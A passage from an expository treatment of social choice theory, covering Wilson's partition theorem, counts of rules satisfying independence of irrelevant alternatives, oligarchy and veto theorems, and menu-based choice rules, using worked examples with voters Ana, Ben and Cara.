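- an inverse dictatorship, in which society reverses every strict preference of one individual.

Wilson's partition theorem also drops non-imposition, leaving IIA as the only condition besides the framework. Every rule then divides the alternatives into classes with a fixed ranking, and society strictly prefers x to y at every profile if x's class is above y's. Within a class of three or more alternatives, the rule is null, dictatorial or inversely dictatorial, and different classes may have different dictators. Within a class of two, the rule can compare the alternatives by any method that does not always give the same strict result.

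### A rule with no dictator

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara use a rule that always ranks the park last and ranks the clinic against the library by majority vote. The result is always an ordering, because the park is below both of the others and two alternatives cannot form a cycle. The rule satisfies IIA, because the vote depends only on how people rank the clinic and the library, and the park's position is fixed. It also treats the three voters alike.

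| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | clinic | library | park |
| Ben | library | park | clinic |
| Cara | park | clinic | library |

Majority voting on every pair would produce a cycle at this profile. The fixed-last-place rule puts the park last and ranks the clinic above the library, because Ana and Cara prefer the clinic to the library.

No voter is a dictator, since the rule overrides anyone who prefers the park to the clinic. No voter is an inverse dictator either, since anyone who prefers the clinic to the park gets that result. IIA and Arrow's framework alone therefore do not imply dictatorship. But the park stays last even if all three voters put it first, which violates weak Pareto and non-imposition.

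The proof of Arrow's theorem fails at the field expansion step. Ana and Ben together are decisive for the clinic over the library. To extend their power to the park, society would have to rank the park above the clinic at some profile, but this rule never does, so their power does not extend to the park.

### Where the fixed ranking comes from

Here x ≽ y means that society ranks x at least as high as y in at least one profile. Mossel and Tamuz (2009), in *Complete Characterization of Functions Satisfying the Conditions of Arrow's Theorem*, prove that under IIA this relation is an ordering. They credit the lemma essentially to Wilson.

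The relation ≽ is complete because, at any profile, society ranks x at least as high as y or y at least as high as x, which gives x ≽ y or y ≽ x.

For transitivity, suppose x ≽ y and y ≽ z. Then society ranks x at least as high as y at some profile P, and y at least as high as z at some profile Q. There is a profile R at which each person ranks x against y as at P, and y against z as at Q, because the two comparisons share only y and cannot conflict.

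| The person's view at P | The person's view at Q | Ranking at R |
|---|---|---|
| x above y | y above z | x, y, z |
| x above y | z above y | y last, x and z in either order |
| y above x | y above z | y first, x and z in either order |
| y above x | z above y | z, y, x |

Ties cause no difficulty. The rest of the argument takes four lines.

| Line | What licenses it |
|---|---|
| The rule must rank the alternatives at R | Unrestricted domain |
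| Society ranks x at least as high as y at R | IIA, from P |
| Society ranks y at least as high as z at R | IIA, from Q |
| Society ranks x at least as high as z at R | Transitivity of the social ordering |

Therefore x ≽ z. IIA enters when the proof brings results from two different profiles together at a third.

Without IIA the lemma can fail. Suppose a rule returns z, x, y when Ana ranks x first, and y, z, x otherwise. Society ranks x above y at some profiles and y above z at others, but it ranks z above x at all of them, so the relation is not transitive. The rule violates IIA because, when Ana ranks x first, she can reverse the social ranking of x and y by moving z to the top of her ranking.

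Two alternatives x and y belong to the same class if x ≽ y and y ≽ x. If only x ≽ y holds, society strictly prefers x to y at every profile. Within a class, both relations hold for every pair, so the rule satisfies non-imposition. By IIA, the social ranking within a class does not depend on how people rank alternatives outside it. Wilson's impossibility theorem therefore applies to each class of three or more alternatives, and the partition theorem follows.

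### Deriving Wilson's theorem from Arrow's

In *A note on social choice theory without the Pareto principle*, Malawski and Zhou (1994) showed that Wilson's impossibility theorem follows from Arrow's, although Wilson's looks more general. They proved that a rule satisfying IIA and non-imposition is null, satisfies weak Pareto, or satisfies inverse Pareto, under which society strictly prefers y to x whenever everyone strictly prefers x to y.

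To see why, suppose the rule is not null, so at some profile society strictly prefers a to b. Let c be any third alternative. By non-imposition, society ranks b at least as high as c at some profile. Combining the two profiles as in the lemma gives one at which society ranks a above b and b at least as high as c, and therefore a above c. Similarly, society ranks c at least as high as a at some profile, and combining that profile with the first gives one at which society ranks c above b. As in field expansion, repeating these two steps covers every ordered pair, so for any two alternatives, society strictly prefers each to the other at some profile.

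By IIA, society ranks x against y the same way at every profile where everyone strictly prefers x to y. Suppose it ranks x at least as high as y at these profiles. For any third alternative z, there is a profile at which society strictly prefers y to z. If we keep everyone's ranking of y against z from that profile and put x at the top of every individual ranking, society ranks x at least as high as y and still ranks y above z, so it ranks x above z. By IIA, it does so whenever everyone prefers x to z.

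A matching construction, with y at the bottom of every ranking, shows that society ranks z above y whenever everyone does. Repeating these two steps proves weak Pareto for every pair. If society instead ranks y at least as high as x when everyone prefers x to y, the same argument with the social preferences reversed proves inverse Pareto.

Under weak Pareto, Arrow's theorem gives a dictator. Under inverse Pareto, reversing the social ranking at every profile gives a new rule that still produces orderings and satisfies IIA, and now also satisfies weak Pareto. By Arrow's theorem the new rule has a dictator, who is an inverse dictator under the original rule. Only this last stage requires a finite population.

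In *A necessary and sufficient condition for Wilson's impossibility theorem with strict non-imposition*, Tanaka (2003) works through the inverse case directly by reversing the social preferences in the proof that uses decisive groups.

Malawski and Zhou concluded that the Pareto principle is "virtually redundant" in Arrow's theorem. The argument shows that very little of it is needed once non-imposition is assumed. A non-null rule that satisfies IIA and non-imposition also satisfies weak Pareto for every pair, as long as there is one pair for which it does not reverse a unanimous strict preference. But non-imposition is not redundant, since the fixed-last-place rule satisfies all the other conditions.

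Yasusuke Murakami had already used the strategy of first deriving weak or inverse Pareto and then treating each case separately in 1968, before Wilson's paper. Cato (2012), in *Social choice without the Pareto principle*, applies it to weaker requirements on social preference. Because Murakami assumed the strong form of non-imposition that Arrow had used in 1950, later writers described Wilson's theorem as stronger than Murakami's. But Holliday and Kelley, in *A note on Murakami's theorems and incomplete social choice*, point out that the two theorems are equally strong, since in this setting a rule satisfies the strong form exactly when it satisfies the weak form and is not null.

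### Why inverse dictators need a separate exclusion

Arrow's theorem is false if non-imposition replaces weak Pareto, though writers sometimes state it that way. Suppose society's ranking is always the reverse of Ana's. This rule accepts every profile, always returns an ordering and satisfies IIA. It can also return any ranking of the three projects, so it satisfies even the strong form of non-imposition. Yet nobody is a dictator, because if all three voters rank the projects clinic, library, park, society ranks them park, library, clinic.

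A correct version of the impossibility theorem without the Pareto condition must exclude inverse dictators as well as dictators. If it uses the weak form of non-imposition, it must also exclude the null rule. Arrow's 1950 conditions included positive association, which rules out inverse dictators because raising an alternative in an inverse dictator's ranking can lower it in society's.

The error is easier to make because papers define "dictatorial" differently. Mossel and Tamuz, like Cato and Sekiguchi (2010) in *A Generalization of Campbell and Kelly's Trade-off Theorem*, call a rule dictatorial whether it follows one voter's strict preferences or reverses them, so a rule they call "dictatorial" may be an inverse dictatorship. *Agenda manipulation-proofness, stalemates, and redundant elicitation in preference aggregation* (2022) distinguishes the two, and presents a 1973 theorem by Bengt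 Hansson that explicitly assumes the rule is not inversely dictatorial.

### When the dictator is indifferent

Wilson's theorems narrow down the rules that satisfy IIA, but not every rule that fits their description satisfies it. The rule must also rank alternatives when the dictator is indifferent between them, and some ways of doing this can violate IIA or produce a cycle. Suppose a company's chief executive is indifferent among x, y and z, and leaves each of the three comparisons to a different subordinate. One may put x above y, another y above z and the third z above x, which forms a cycle.

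Mossel and Tamuz give an exact condition. When a dictator or inverse dictator is indifferent, a second rule must settle the tie using only the other people's preferences, and this rule must itself satisfy IIA. The second rule has its own fixed ranking and classes, and may have its own dictators, whose ties pass to a further rule.

1. If the fixed ranking puts x and y in different classes, follow it.
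2. If they are the only two members of their class, use any method that depends only on how people rank x and y.
3. If their class is larger and the rule is null there, declare a tie.
4. If their class is larger and has a dictator or inverse dictator with a strict preference between x and y, follow or reverse that preference.
5. If that person is indifferent, remove them and start again with the next rule.

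A social welfare function satisfies IIA if and only if it has this form. The characterisation may also help with approximate versions of Arrow's theorem, in which the conditions need to hold for most profiles but not all.

The rules can be elaborate. In an example from Mossel and Tamuz, a chief executive ranks four options. If she is indifferent between x and y, a subordinate decides, and if the subordinate is also indifferent, x ranks above y. If she is indifferent between z and w, the other employees take a majority vote. To complete the rule, the company could rank either of x and y above either of z and w whenever she is indifferent between the two. The result satisfies IIA and weak Pareto, and everyone else can affect the ranking only where the chief executive is indifferent.

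### Counting the rules when ties are allowed

The exact characterisation makes it possible to count the rules. Three alternatives have 13 orderings, so two voters can produce 13² = 169 profiles. There are therefore 13¹⁶⁹ social welfare functions, a 189-digit number.

We can count those that satisfy IIA by considering each possible fixed ranking. If the fixed ranking has no ties, it is the social ranking at every profile. There are six such rankings, so this case gives six rules.

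If the fixed ranking ties one pair, the third alternative is always first or always last, so there are 3 × 2 = 6 such rankings. Each voter can prefer either member of the tied pair or be indifferent, so two voters have nine combinations of views. The rule can return any of three results for each combination, which gives 3⁹ = 19,683 ways to compare the pair. Two of these return the same strict result for every combination and are already counted among the six constant rules. That leaves 19,681 for each fixed ranking, or 6 × 19,681 = 118,086 in total.

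If the fixed ranking ties all three alternatives, the rule is null, dictatorial or inversely dictatorial. There is one null rule. Otherwise, society follows or reverses the ranking of one of the two voters, which makes four possibilities. Each needs a rule for the other voter to settle the ties.

Mossel and Tamuz express this as a recursive formula. Let q₃(v) be the number of rules that satisfy IIA for three alternatives and v voters, and let q₂(v) be the number for two alternatives. Then q₂(v) = 3^(3^v), and

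q₃(v) = 6 + 6 × (q₂(v) − 2) + 1 + 2v × q₃(v − 1).

With no voters, a rule is one of the 13 orderings, so q₃(0) = 13. For one voter, the formula gives 6 + 6 × 25 + 1 + 2 × 13 = 183. For two voters, the part of the formula for a fixed ranking that ties everything is 1 + 4 × 183 = 733.

| Conditions, for two voters and three alternatives | Calculation | Number of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain and a social ordering | 13¹⁶⁹ | about 1.8 × 10¹⁸⁸ |
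| These and IIA | 6 + 118,086 + 733 | 118,825 |
| These, IIA and non-imposition | 1 + 4 × 183 | 733 |
| These, IIA and weak Pareto | 2 × 183 | 366 |

Non-imposition allows a fixed ranking only if it ties all the alternatives, so 733 rules satisfy the condition. Weak Pareto also excludes the null rule and the 366 inverse dictatorships. Each of the remaining 366 rules makes one of the two voters a dictator. Rules with the same dictator differ only in how they settle that voter's ties.

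More than 99% of the 118,825 rules keep one alternative permanently first or last and leave the order of the other two open. Many of these rules treat the voters alike, which means that it does not matter which voter holds which view. The nine combinations of views then reduce to six, so there are 3⁶ − 2 = 727 suitable ways to compare the open pair. Adding the constant rules and the null rule gives 6 × 727 + 6 + 1 = 4,369 rules that treat both voters alike. Of these, only the null rule satisfies non-imposition.

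With three voters, the number of rules satisfying IIA rises to about 46 trillion, and almost all of them again fix one alternative's place. Only 3 × 118,825 = 356,475 of the IIA rules satisfy weak Pareto.

### The 94 rules for strict rankings

With two voters, three alternatives and no ties in individual or social rankings, a computer can list every rule (social welfare function) that satisfies IIA. There are 36 profiles and six possible social rankings for each, which gives 6³⁶ rules, or about 10²⁸. Tang and Lin (2009), in *Computer-aided proofs of Arrow's and other impossibility theorems*, used a program that assigns social rankings to profiles one at a time and backtracks whenever the partial rule violates a condition. With IIA as the only condition, it found 94 rules.

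We can get the same number by hand from Wilson's partition theorem. Six rules are constant. There are also six ways to fix one alternative at the top or bottom, which leaves the order of the other two open. The two voters have four combinations of strict preferences over that pair, so there are 2⁴ = 16 rules for ranking it. Two of these are constant and already counted, which leaves 6 × 14 = 84 rules. The null rule is excluded because it needs ties, so the only other rules are two dictatorships and two inverse dictatorships. The total is 6 + 84 + 4 = 94, and Tang and Lin's list has the same breakdown. When they added weak Pareto, only the two dictatorships remained.

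Kerber, Lange and Rowat (2016) describe one of the 84 in *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning*. This rule always puts a first, and ranks b above c unless both voters prefer c to b. It can therefore return only two rankings, a > b > c and a > c > b, which differ only in the order of b and c.

With two voters, each pair has 16 possible functions, so 16³ = 4,096 combinations satisfy IIA. Transitivity excludes all but 94 of them, because the rest produce a cycle at some profile.

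Tang and Lin suggested that the impossibility in Arrow's theorem comes mostly from IIA, not from a conflict between IIA and weak Pareto. Counting the rules that satisfy weak Pareto, without requiring IIA, gives this some support. If the two voters have the same ranking, weak Pareto requires society to adopt it. If their rankings differ on one, two or three pairs, society has two, three or six permissible rankings. Multiplying these numbers over all 36 profiles gives 6¹⁸ (about 100 trillion) rules within Arrow's framework that satisfy weak Pareto, compared with 94 that satisfy IIA.

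Tang and Lin also generalized the pattern in their list to a theorem about strict rankings. On any three alternatives, a rule that satisfies IIA is dictatorial, is inversely dictatorial, or produces at most two social rankings, which differ on at most one pair. They extended the proof to more voters by showing that any counterexample yields one with fewer voters when two of the voters are required to always agree.

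Chatterjee and Sen (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Social Choice Theory*, saw Tang and Lin's theorem as evidence that IIA can produce a negative result without a further condition such as non-imposition. They said they knew of no other Arrow-type result that used only IIA. Wilson's 1972 partition theorem had already done so, and it also covers ties. Tang and Lin noted that the two results are closely related.

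Chatterjee and Sen judged that the rules other than dictatorship and inverse dictatorship "are not satisfactory", but this judgement relies on something besides IIA. The rule that always puts the park last treats voters alike and gives a consistent ranking. The objection is that nobody's opinion of the park can affect its position, and an impossibility theorem needs a condition such as non-imposition to exclude the rule on that ground.

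### How many comparisons can stay open

Under IIA, a rule that treats voters alike must ignore their preferences on most pairs when there are three or more alternatives. With at least two voters, no class can have a dictator or inverse dictator, so the rule must be null on every class of three or more. The ranking can depend on preferences only within classes of two, and m alternatives contain at most m/2 of these. With ten alternatives, preferences can affect at most 5 of the 45 pairs, and with 100 alternatives, at most 50 of 4,950.

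When individuals have power over larger classes of alternatives, fewer pairs have a fixed social ranking. Donald Campbell and Jerry Kelly showed in 1993 that at least half of all pairs have a fixed social ranking unless some individual has power over at least half of them. Cato and Sekiguchi generalised this result by comparing how unequally different rules distribute power. The table shows the case where three people share six alternatives and each class has a dictator.

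| Class sizes | Pairs each person controls | Fixed pairs, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 12 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 3, 1, 0 | 11 |
| 6 | 15, 0, 0 | 0 |

Cato and Sekiguchi prove that, among rules with a dictator or inverse dictator in every class, those that divide the alternatives more equally always have more fixed pairs. Only a rule that gives one person power over every pair has no fixed pairs.

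## When society need not produce a full ranking

Wilson kept the social ordering and gave up weak Pareto. Other theorists relaxed the demand for an ordering while keeping weak Pareto, IIA and an unrestricted domain. The economist James Buchanan had criticised that demand in 1954 for treating a group as a being with a rationality of its own. Arrow replied that transitivity is useful in practice because it makes the final choice independent of "the path to it", as Cato (2017) recounts in *Collective rationality and decisiveness coherence*.

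Most of this work still requires the rule to compare every pair of alternatives, ranking one above the other or declaring a tie, but weakens the requirement that these comparisons be transitive. Quasi-transitivity requires only strict social preference to be transitive. Acyclicity requires only that no chain of strict social preferences leads back to where it started.

| Requirement | If x is above y and y is above z | If x is above y and y ties with z |
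|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | x is above z | x is above z |
| Quasi-transitivity | x is above z | x is above z or ties with it |
| Acyclicity | x is above z or ties with it | any result |
| None | any result | any result |

### Sen's no-objection rule

In 1969 Amartya Sen showed that quasi-transitivity is compatible with all of Arrow's other conditions. His example, now called the Pareto extension rule, puts x above y if somebody prefers x to y and nobody prefers y to x. If neither alternative passes this test, the two tie.

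Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara apply the rule to the first profile from the proof of Arrow's theorem.

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | clinic | library | park |
| Ben | library | park | clinic |
| Cara | library | park | clinic |

All three prefer the library to the park, so society ranks the library above the park. Ana disagrees with the other two about the clinic and the library, so those tie. The clinic and the park also tie. This is not an ordering, because in an ordering the library and the park would have to tie with each other if both tie with the clinic.

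Strict social preference is still transitive. If nobody prefers y to x or z to y, then nobody prefers z to x, and anyone who strictly prefers x to y or y to z also strictly prefers x to z. The rule satisfies IIA and weak Pareto. It has no dictator, because one person's preference for x over y becomes a social tie if any other voter prefers y to x.

Field expansion still works, since each of its steps combines two strict social preferences. The group contraction lemma fails at the profile above. All three voters together are decisive, and the lemma would make either Ana alone or Ben and Cara together decisive. Because the library is above the park and the park ties with the clinic, the proof concludes that the library is above the clinic. Quasi-transitivity does not justify that step, so neither part of the group becomes decisive.

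### The oligarchy theorem

Under quasi-transitivity, the overlap of any two decisive groups is still decisive. To prove this, let G and H be decisive groups and take any profile P at which everyone who belongs to both prefers x to y. We construct a second profile Q by moving a third alternative, z.

| People | Ranking at Q |
|---|---|
| In both G and H | x, z, y |
| Only in G | x and y as at P, then z |
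| Only in H | z, then x and y as at P |
| In neither | x and y as at P, then z |

At Q, society prefers x to z because everyone in G does, and z to y because everyone in H does. It therefore prefers x to y at Q by quasi-transitivity, and at P by IIA. People outside the overlap could rank x and y in any way, so the overlap is decisive over (x, y), and the same argument works for every other pair. The overlap cannot be empty, because the argument would then put x above y even when everyone prefers y to x, contrary to weak Pareto.

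With finitely many people, the overlap of all the decisive groups is itself the smallest decisive group, M. Each member of M has a veto, meaning that whenever he or she strictly prefers one alternative to another, society does not rank the second above the first.

Weymark (1984) gives a short proof in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*. Suppose some members of M prefer x to y at a profile P, but society prefers y to x. Let w be a third alternative and construct this profile.

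| People | Ranking at Q |
|---|---|
| Members of M who prefer x to y | x, w, y |
| Other members of M | x and y as at P, then w |
| Everyone else | w, then x and y as at P |

By IIA, society still prefers y to x. Everyone in M prefers x to w, so society does too, and by quasi-transitivity it prefers y to w. Only the people in the second row prefer y to w, and everyone else prefers w to y. By IIA and field expansion, the people in the second row are therefore decisive. This group is smaller than M, which was the smallest decisive group, so the supposition was false. If the second row is empty, M unanimously prefers x to y, so society must too, which also contradicts the supposition.

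Allan Gibbard proved the oligarchy theorem in 1969 but published it only in 2014. In *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* (2014), he presents it as a reply to Frederic Schick, who had proposed to escape Arrow's theorem by letting social indifference be intransitive. Gibbard shows that every rule satisfying Arrow's remaining conditions is a "liberum veto oligarchy", in which one group of people decides any issue on which it is unanimous, and society is indifferent on any issue that divides the group. The liberum veto let any single member of the old Polish parliament block its decisions.

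The oligarchy may have any number of members, and a sole member is a dictator. If the rule treats voters alike, everyone must belong to the oligarchy. Weymark shows that if we also strengthen weak Pareto to strong Pareto, Sen's rule is the only one that meets all the conditions. Strong Pareto requires society to prefer x to y when somebody prefers x and nobody prefers y, and to be indifferent when everyone is. Because everyone has a veto, any objection blocks a strict social preference. If nobody objects, strong Pareto determines the result.

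Giving every voter a veto makes Sen's rule indecisive, because it produces a strict preference between two alternatives only when all the voters agree. If each voter is equally likely to prefer either alternative, independently of the others, this happens in a quarter of comparisons with three voters and in one out of 512 with ten.

An oligarchy of two is more decisive, but it ignores other people whenever its members disagree. Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein, who published the first proof of Gibbard's theorem in 1972, showed that this conflicts with positive responsiveness. That condition requires society to rank x strictly above y if x was at least level with y and one person's preference then shifts towards x. When the two oligarchs disagree, x and y tie whatever a third voter prefers, so the third voter's shift cannot break the tie.

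### Leaving some pairs unranked

Society could instead keep transitivity and leave some pairs unranked, which is different from calling them equally good. Weymark shows that this also leads to an oligarchy. The proof of the veto still works if we suppose only that society ranks y at least as high as x, instead of supposing that it prefers y to x. Full transitivity still implies that society prefers y to w, and the same contradiction follows. So when one member of the oligarchy prefers x and another prefers y, society must leave x and y unranked.

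This gives another way to prove Arrow's theorem. If social preferences are both complete and transitive, two oligarchs who disagreed about x and y would leave them both tied and unranked. That is impossible, so the oligarchy can have only one member.

Weymark also points out that treating two alternatives as tied, rather than leaving them unranked, may make little difference in practice. If no individual is indifferent between any two alternatives, an oligarchy leaves the same alternatives unbeaten either way.

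### Ruling out only cycles

Acyclicity is enough to guarantee that every finite set of alternatives includes at least one that society ranks below no other. It also allows rules without an oligarchy. Suppose Dan joins Ana, Ben and Cara, and the four rank one project above another if at least three of them prefer it, and otherwise treat the two as tied.

With three projects, this rule never produces a cycle. A cycle would need three winning groups, each missing at most one of the four voters, so at least one voter would belong to all three. That voter's preferences would then be cyclic, which is impossible. The rule satisfies IIA and weak Pareto, and it treats all voters alike and all projects alike. No voter has a veto, because the other three can always prevail.

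A fourth project, a pool, is enough to create a cycle.

| Voter | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | clinic | library | park | pool |
| Ben | library | park | pool | clinic |
| Cara | park | pool | clinic | library |
| Dan | pool | clinic | library | park |

Everyone but Ben prefers the clinic to the library, everyone but Cara prefers the library to the park, everyone but Dan prefers the park to the pool, and everyone but Ana prefers the pool to the clinic.

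Blau and Deb's *Social Decision Functions and the Veto* (1977) studies acyclic rules that are neutral and monotonic, meaning that extra support for an alternative never harms it. If such a rule satisfies IIA and there are at least as many alternatives as people, someone has a veto over every pair. Suppose nobody does. Then for each person there is a profile at which society overrules that person's strict preference on some pair. By monotonicity, all the others together can overrule that person on this pair, and by neutrality they can do so on every pair. Rotating the rankings as in the table then produces a cycle. Where individuals may be indifferent, Blau and Deb find a hierarchy of vetoes that includes everyone.

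Mas-Colell and Sonnenschein showed that an acyclic rule satisfying weak Pareto, IIA and positive responsiveness gives someone a veto over every pair, as Ferejohn and Grether (1977) report in *Some new impossibility theorems*. Their theorem requires neither neutrality nor a minimum ratio of alternatives to people. It does not apply to the three-out-of-four rule, which is not positively responsive. If two of the four voters prefer one project and two prefer the other, the projects tie, and they still tie if one voter becomes indifferent.

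In *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules*, Blair and Pollak (1982) dropped positive responsiveness, neutrality and monotonicity, and reached a weaker conclusion. If there are more alternatives than people, someone can veto at least a certain number of pairwise decisions, which depends on how many alternatives and people there are. As the number of alternatives grows, the share of pairs that some individual can veto approaches one.

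| Theorem | Strict social preference | Conditions besides IIA and unrestricted domain | Who has a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibbard | Transitive | Weak Pareto | Every member of one decisive group, over every pair |
| Mas-Colell and Sonnenschein | Acyclic | Weak Pareto and positive responsiveness | Someone, over every pair |
| Blau and Deb | Acyclic | Neutrality, monotonicity, and at least as many alternatives as people | Someone, over every pair |
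| Blair and Pollak | Acyclic | Weak Pareto, and more alternatives than people | Someone, over at least a critical number of pairs |

The rotated rankings also yield a result that does not use IIA. Cato assumes that an acyclic rule has an unrestricted domain and satisfies weak Pareto, and that there are at least as many alternatives as people. Then some person must belong to every decisive group. Otherwise, each person would be missing from some decisive group, so everyone except that person would together be decisive, and the rotated rankings would produce a cycle.

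Without IIA, belonging to every decisive group may give a voter very little power. The points method with three voters and three alternatives satisfies the assumptions of this result, and its only decisive group consists of all three voters. Ana therefore belongs to every decisive group, but at the first profile in this section, Ben and Cara get the library ranked above the clinic even though she prefers the clinic.

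Dropping even acyclicity removes the impossibility, because pairwise majority fails Arrow's conditions only by producing cycles.

### The exact condition for a dictator

Arrow's proof does not require full transitivity. Cato isolates the part it does require in a condition called decisiveness coherence. Under this condition, if society ranks x at least as high as y, and every member of some decisive group prefers y to z, then society must rank x above z. The same must hold if every member of a decisive group prefers x to y and society ranks y at least as high as z.

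Cato proves that a rule with an unrestricted domain that satisfies weak Pareto and IIA has a dictator if and only if it satisfies decisiveness coherence. Both lemmas in the proof of Arrow's theorem need transitivity only when one of the two social preferences being combined comes from a decisive group. In the field expansion lemma, that group is the whole population. In the contraction lemma, it is the group G that the proof splits. Everyone in G prefers y to z, so if society ranks z at least as high as x, society must rank y above x by decisiveness coherence.

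For the converse, suppose Ana is a dictator. Every decisive group must include her, because a group without her would lose whenever she opposed it. If society ranks x at least as high as y, Ana cannot strictly prefer y to x. If a decisive group prefers y to z, so does she. Her preferences are transitive, so she prefers x to z, and therefore society does too.

A dictatorial rule can still produce cycles. Suppose society follows all of Ana's strict preferences, but when she is indifferent between two options, it ranks the clinic above the library, the library above the park, and the park above the clinic. This rule satisfies IIA, weak Pareto and decisiveness coherence, but it produces a cycle whenever Ana is indifferent among all three. If individuals always have strict preferences, society copies the dictator's ranking, so no cycle can occur.

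Weaker forms of coherence correspond exactly to weaker concentrations of power. Each row below shows when society must put x above z under a rule that satisfies Arrow's other conditions.

| Between x and y | Between y and z | Equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| A decisive group prefers x | A decisive group prefers y | There is a unique smallest decisive group |
| Society prefers x | A decisive group prefers y | There is an oligarchy |
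| Society ranks x at least as high | A decisive group prefers y | There is a dictator |

The last two rows also require the same conclusion when the decisive group and society change places. The first two rows differ because a smallest decisive group need not contain anyone with a veto. For example, a rule could follow strict preferences when they are unanimous and otherwise use the fixed cycle among the clinic, the library and the park. The whole population is then the smallest decisive group, but the fixed cycle can override any one person's preference.

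### Choosing from menus

All these rules compare alternatives in pairs, regardless of what else is available. Gibbard (2014), in *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*, calls this feature fixity and attributes Arrow's impossibility mainly to combining fixity with independence. He argues that Arrow's case for independence undermines any reason for fixity. A rule that drops fixity can specify what society chooses from each menu (set of available alternatives) without deriving those choices from a single social preference.

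Some consistency between choices from different menus may still be desirable. Charles Plott proposed path independence, which captures the benefit Arrow had claimed for transitivity. Suppose society divides a menu into parts, chooses from each part, and then chooses from the winners. Path independence requires the final result to be the same however the menu was divided. Some path-independent choice rules do not maximise any social preference, so the condition looked like a possible way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result.

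In a 1976 paper, reprinted in Suzumura's *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures* (2007), Douglas Blair, Georges Bordes, Jerry Kelly and Kotaro Suzumura applied weak Pareto and IIA only to choices between two alternatives. They proved that, with at least three voters, any path-independent rule that satisfies these conditions gives someone a veto over every such choice.

The proof recovers a quasi-transitive preference from the choices. Say that x beats y if society chooses x alone from the two, and suppose x beats y and y beats z. When choosing from all three, society can start with y and z. It keeps y, and then x beats y, so x is the only choice. If society instead starts with x and y, it keeps x and then chooses between x and z. Path independence requires the same result, so x beats z. Beating is therefore transitive, and the reasoning behind the oligarchy theorem applies.

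Suzumura and his co-authors also tried a weaker condition, named after Herman Chernoff: if society chooses x from a menu, it must also choose x from any smaller menu that contains x. This rules out cycles of pairwise choices, because every alternative in a cycle loses to another and so could not be chosen from the menu that contains them all. With at least four voters, Chernoff's condition, weak Pareto, IIA and positive responsiveness again give someone a veto. The four authors concluded that the existence of a social preference behind the choices "is not the culprit" in the impossibility theorems.

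A rule can avoid these results by using different standards for small and large menus. One such rule chooses from each menu the smallest set of alternatives whose members all beat everything outside the set by a majority. From a pair, it chooses the majority winner, or both alternatives if they tie. At Condorcet's profile, it chooses all three alternatives from the full menu. The rule violates Chernoff's condition because it chooses A from the full menu but only C when A and C are the only alternatives available.

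Whether that is a fault depends on what makes choices inconsistent. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Sen argued that choices, unlike statements, cannot contradict each other on their own. We can call them inconsistent only if we know what the chooser is trying to do. Someone who wants a large slice of cake but thinks it rude to take the largest will choose the smaller of two slices. If a still larger slice is added, they will take the larger of the first two. These choices violate Chernoff's condition but follow from a sensible aim.

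Sen proved an extension of Arrow's impossibility theorem that does not require social choice to be internally consistent. It relies instead on conditions about which alternatives people's preferences can exclude from being chosen.

### Two independence conditions and serial dictatorship

The 1976 theorems establish power over choices from pairs, but those choices need not determine choices from larger menus. Man and Takayama's conditions apply to every menu. They are independence of infeasible alternatives and independence of losing alternatives, which Arrow's examples had conflated, and strong unanimity. Strong unanimity requires society to choose y alone from a menu if, for each other alternative on the menu, everyone finds y at least as good and somebody strictly prefers y.

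Man and Takayama prove that with at least three alternatives, any rule satisfying all three conditions is a serial dictatorship. The first dictator keeps his or her favourites from the menu, the second keeps his or her favourites among those, and so on through the population. The rule then chooses the highest of the remaining alternatives in a fixed ranking, which may contain ties. The order of the dictators is the same for every profile and every menu.

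The theorem needs all three conditions. A rule that always chooses the highest alternatives in a fixed ranking satisfies both independence conditions but not strong unanimity. The majority-based rule above satisfies strong unanimity and independence of infeasible alternatives, but removing one joint winner can change which of the others society chooses. In Condorcet's profile, for example, all three alternatives win, but if B drops out, C alone wins. If the points method keeps the original totals, it fails only independence of infeasible alternatives.

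Independence of infeasible alternatives relates choices from the same menu at different profiles, while independence of losing alternatives relates choices from the full set and from smaller menus at the same profile. If everyone moves the members of any menu Y to the top of their ranking without changing the order of those members, strong unanimity and independence of losing alternatives ensure that society chooses only members of Y from the full set. Society therefore chooses the same alternatives from Y as from the full set, and independence of infeasible alternatives implies that it also chooses them from Y at the original profile.

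The choice from any menu Y is thus the same as the choice from the full set at a modified profile. Independence of losing alternatives then links that choice to the choice from any smaller menu inside Y. Together, the conditions imply consistency between every menu and its subsets, although independence of losing alternatives alone compares smaller menus only with the full set.

Man and Takayama's main lemma relies on both conditions. If some people have x as their only favourite and everyone else has y as theirs, society cannot choose any third alternative, z, from the full set.

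1. Move x to just below y for everyone whose favourite is y. Everyone now prefers x to z, so society cannot choose z from the full set.
2. Nobody has changed how they rank y against z. Society chose z from the full set before, so it must still be willing to choose z from the pair {y, z}. If it now chose y from the full set, it would have to choose y alone from that pair. So it chooses x from the full set, and therefore x alone from {x, y}.
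3. Go back to the original profile and move y to just below x for everyone whose favourite is x. By the same reasoning, society chooses y alone from {x, y}.
4. Nobody has changed how they rank x against y in either case, so society must make the same choice from {x, y} in both. This is a contradiction.

The rest of the proof starts from Condorcet's profile, with groups in place of individual voters. Suppose society chooses x there, and let S be the group that ranks x above y and y above z. Now let everyone outside S move z to the top. They already preferred z to x, so nobody's ranking of that pair has changed, and x must remain among the choices from the pair. By the lemma, society can choose only x or z from the full set, so it must still choose x and cannot choose y. It therefore chooses x alone from {x, y}, however people outside S rank those two. Man and Takayama then extend S's power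 to every menu, split S, and repeat the argument until one person remains.

This implies a version of Arrow's theorem. If a social welfare function satisfies IIA and strong Pareto, we can define a choice rule that picks the available alternatives ranked highest in the social ordering. This rule satisfies all three conditions, so the social welfare function is a serial dictatorship. Weak Pareto would leave more freedom in how society ranks alternatives when the first dictator is indifferent. Society could, for example, copy that person's ranking, ties included, and ignore everyone else.

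## Restricted preferences, two alternatives and infinite electorates

Arrow's theorem assumes at least three alternatives, unrestricted individual preferences and finitely many people. If any one of these assumptions fails, a rule may be able to satisfy IIA and weak Pareto, always produce a social ordering, and have no dictator.

### Two alternatives

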